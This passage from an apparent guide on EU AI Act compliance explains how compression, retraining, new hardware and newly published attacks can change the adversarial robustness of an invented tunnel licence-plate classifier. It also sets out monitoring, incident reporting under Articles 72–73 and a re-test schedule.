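Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware. Suppose the weights in one layer lie between −0.5 and 0.5. An 8-bit format has 256 possible values, so neighbouring values are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart, and rounding moves each weight by at most 0.002. If the layer adds up 10,000 inputs of size 1 and the rounding errors are independent, they typically shift the sum by about

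$$\frac{1/255}{\sqrt{12}}\times\sqrt{10{,}000}\approx 0.11$$

A shift of that size rarely changes the result for an unaltered plate, where the correct class might lead its closest rival by 6 points. But if an attack has cut the lead to 0.1, a small rounding error can change the result. Clean accuracy can therefore stay almost the same while robust accuracy changes noticeably. Robust accuracy can rise or fall, since rounding may also push a borderline image back to the correct class. However, an attacker who searches on the compressed model will look for rounding errors that help the attack.

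Compression can also make a model falsely appear more robust through gradient masking. Some quantised models round their internal values as well as their weights. The gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so PGD may find no direction to follow. Testers can avoid this by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, while still checking every result on the compressed model. They should also try attack images made on the full-precision version.

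In the invented example, the provider tests a compressed version of the classifier and a version fine-tuned on unaltered foreign plates. It runs the full suite, adapted to each version, on the same 1,000 images.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | 95% interval | Meets the 45% criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, as recorded | 93% | 49% | 46–52% | Yes |
| 2.0 with 8-bit weights | 92% | 45% | 42–48% | No |
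| 2.1, fine-tuned | 95% | 27% | 24–30% | No |

These numbers illustrate the problem and do not predict the loss for a real model. A provider that measured only clean accuracy would probably have installed either new version, and might have advertised version 2.1 as an improvement.

New hardware can have a similar effect without deliberate compression. Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In its draft standard, ISO (2025) asks assessors to account for this reordering.

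### Changed surroundings and new attacks

A model's test results can also stop being valid even if the model hasn't changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a hospital that uses four connected AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second system now receives inputs unlike those in its tests and may perform worse.

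A new camera could do the same at the tunnel. It might sharpen the images, change the colours or sit at a different angle. The 1,000 test images would then no longer represent the images the classifier receives. New plate designs, brighter lamps or a different approach road could have the same effect.

A newly published attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy even if the model and its inputs haven't changed. Testing the new attack can be quick because the full suite has already broken 510 of the 1,000 images, so the testers only need to try it on the other 490. They can stop once it breaks ten of them, which is enough to disprove the claim. This shortcut works only if the weights haven't changed since the full suite was run.

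### When does a change require a new assessment?

Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". According to CERRE, this is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A routine update within a plan the provider declared in advance would therefore not normally count.

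The provider decides how much that plan covers. For the tunnel, the plan could allow fine-tuning on new plate designs if each version passes the full suite at 45% and does no worse than its predecessor against stickers. A plan that allows any "routine retraining" would be too broad, because version 2.1 was routine retraining and lost 22 points of robust accuracy.

A new assessment doesn't always require repeating every test. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This is easy to apply to a new barrier motor, which leaves the classifier's results valid, but much harder to apply to fine-tuning, because the model uses the same weights for every input. The provider would need evidence that a property had not changed, and repeating the test is usually the easiest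 way to get it.

CERRE recommends that the EU's AI Office publish criteria and examples. It lists changes that could affect compliance, including fine-tuning, model distillation, new tools, different filters and changes to human oversight. Removing the tunnel's attendant could therefore be a substantial modification even if the classifier stays the same. CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, and such companies would benefit from clear and narrow criteria. CERRE says its members bear no responsibility for the contents.

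Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the tunnel operator itself fine-tuned the classifier, it would take on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, details of known failures and technical access for testing. The record of residual robustness would contain much of this information.

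A transitional rule could discourage providers from fixing weaknesses in older systems. According to the Omnibus's recitals, a type of system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A provider that retrains an old classifier to resist stickers might lose this exemption.

### Monitoring the classifier in use

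A newly published attack is not a modification, so Article 43 alone would not prompt a new test. Article 72 helps fill that gap. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring should cover how the system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant.

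The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to systems like the tunnel's.

Ordinary monitoring can detect a fall in clean accuracy. Suppose staff check the classifier's answers for 500 randomly chosen lorries each month and raise an alarm if fewer than about 91% are right. If accuracy had dropped from 93% to 90%, they would have about an 80% chance of noticing in any one month.

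The same sample would catch almost no attacks. If one plate in 10,000 were altered, 15,000 lorries a month would include one or two altered plates, and the sample would catch one about every 20 months. A successful attack also looks like a normal entry in the classifier's log. The operator should therefore examine every case where the classifier disagrees with the cargo papers or the attendant, and send the images to the provider. It should also keep staging attacks, because it cannot measure robust accuracy from honest traffic.

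### Reporting serious incidents

If something goes badly wrong, Article 73 requires the provider to tell the authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to serious harm to property or the environment, or to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives these time limits, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

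- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

These are outer limits, and the provider must normally report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident or probably did. It may send an incomplete report first. If other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offers a draft form, and according to Latham & Watkins, the draft guidance explains how these duties relate to each other.

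After a report, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Rushing to retrain the tunnel classifier after a fire could destroy the best evidence of why it misread the plate. The provider should keep a copy of the exact weights, the images, the software versions and the attendant's log. The checksum in the record lets investigators confirm they have the right model.

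Suppose instead that a sticker fools the classifier but the attendant stops the lorry. Nobody is hurt, so this is probably not a serious incident. It is still the first proof that a printed sticker works on the real camera, so it should go into the record and prompt a new test.

### A re-test schedule

The tunnel's provider can agree a schedule like this one with the operator before the classifier goes into use. The time limits are suggestions, except where the Act sets them.

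| Trigger | Tests to repeat | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or retraining | All tests, including side effects and results by class | Before installation |
| Lower precision, new chip or new software libraries | Clean accuracy by class, full suite and stickers, with checks for gradient masking | Before installation |
| New camera, lighting or plate design | Clean accuracy, fog and stickers on new images, then the full suite on those images | Before the change, or within a month if it was unexpected |
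| Change to the attendant's role, papers check or barrier rules | Staged lorries | Before the change |
| Newly published attack that fits the threat model | The new attack on images that have survived so far | Within 30 days |
| Fall in accuracy or a near miss | Tests for the suspected cause, then any others it affects | Start within a week |
| Serious incident | Tests on a preserved copy, then all tests on the repaired version | Report within the Article 73 limits, and test repairs before reopening |
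| No other trigger | All tests, with new images and a fresh search for attacks | Every year |

ISO's draft leaves the frequency of checks to the risk assessment, so a tunnel without an attendant might need them every three months. For models that keep learning while in use, the draft requires tests on both the old and the new data, since a model can improve on new plates while getting worse on familiar ones.

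The operator also needs a rule for the time between a failed test and a repair. If a new attack shows that the claim is false, retraining and testing a better classifier could take weeks. The simplest rule is to stop the classifier from admitting lorries and have the attendant check each one until the new version passes.
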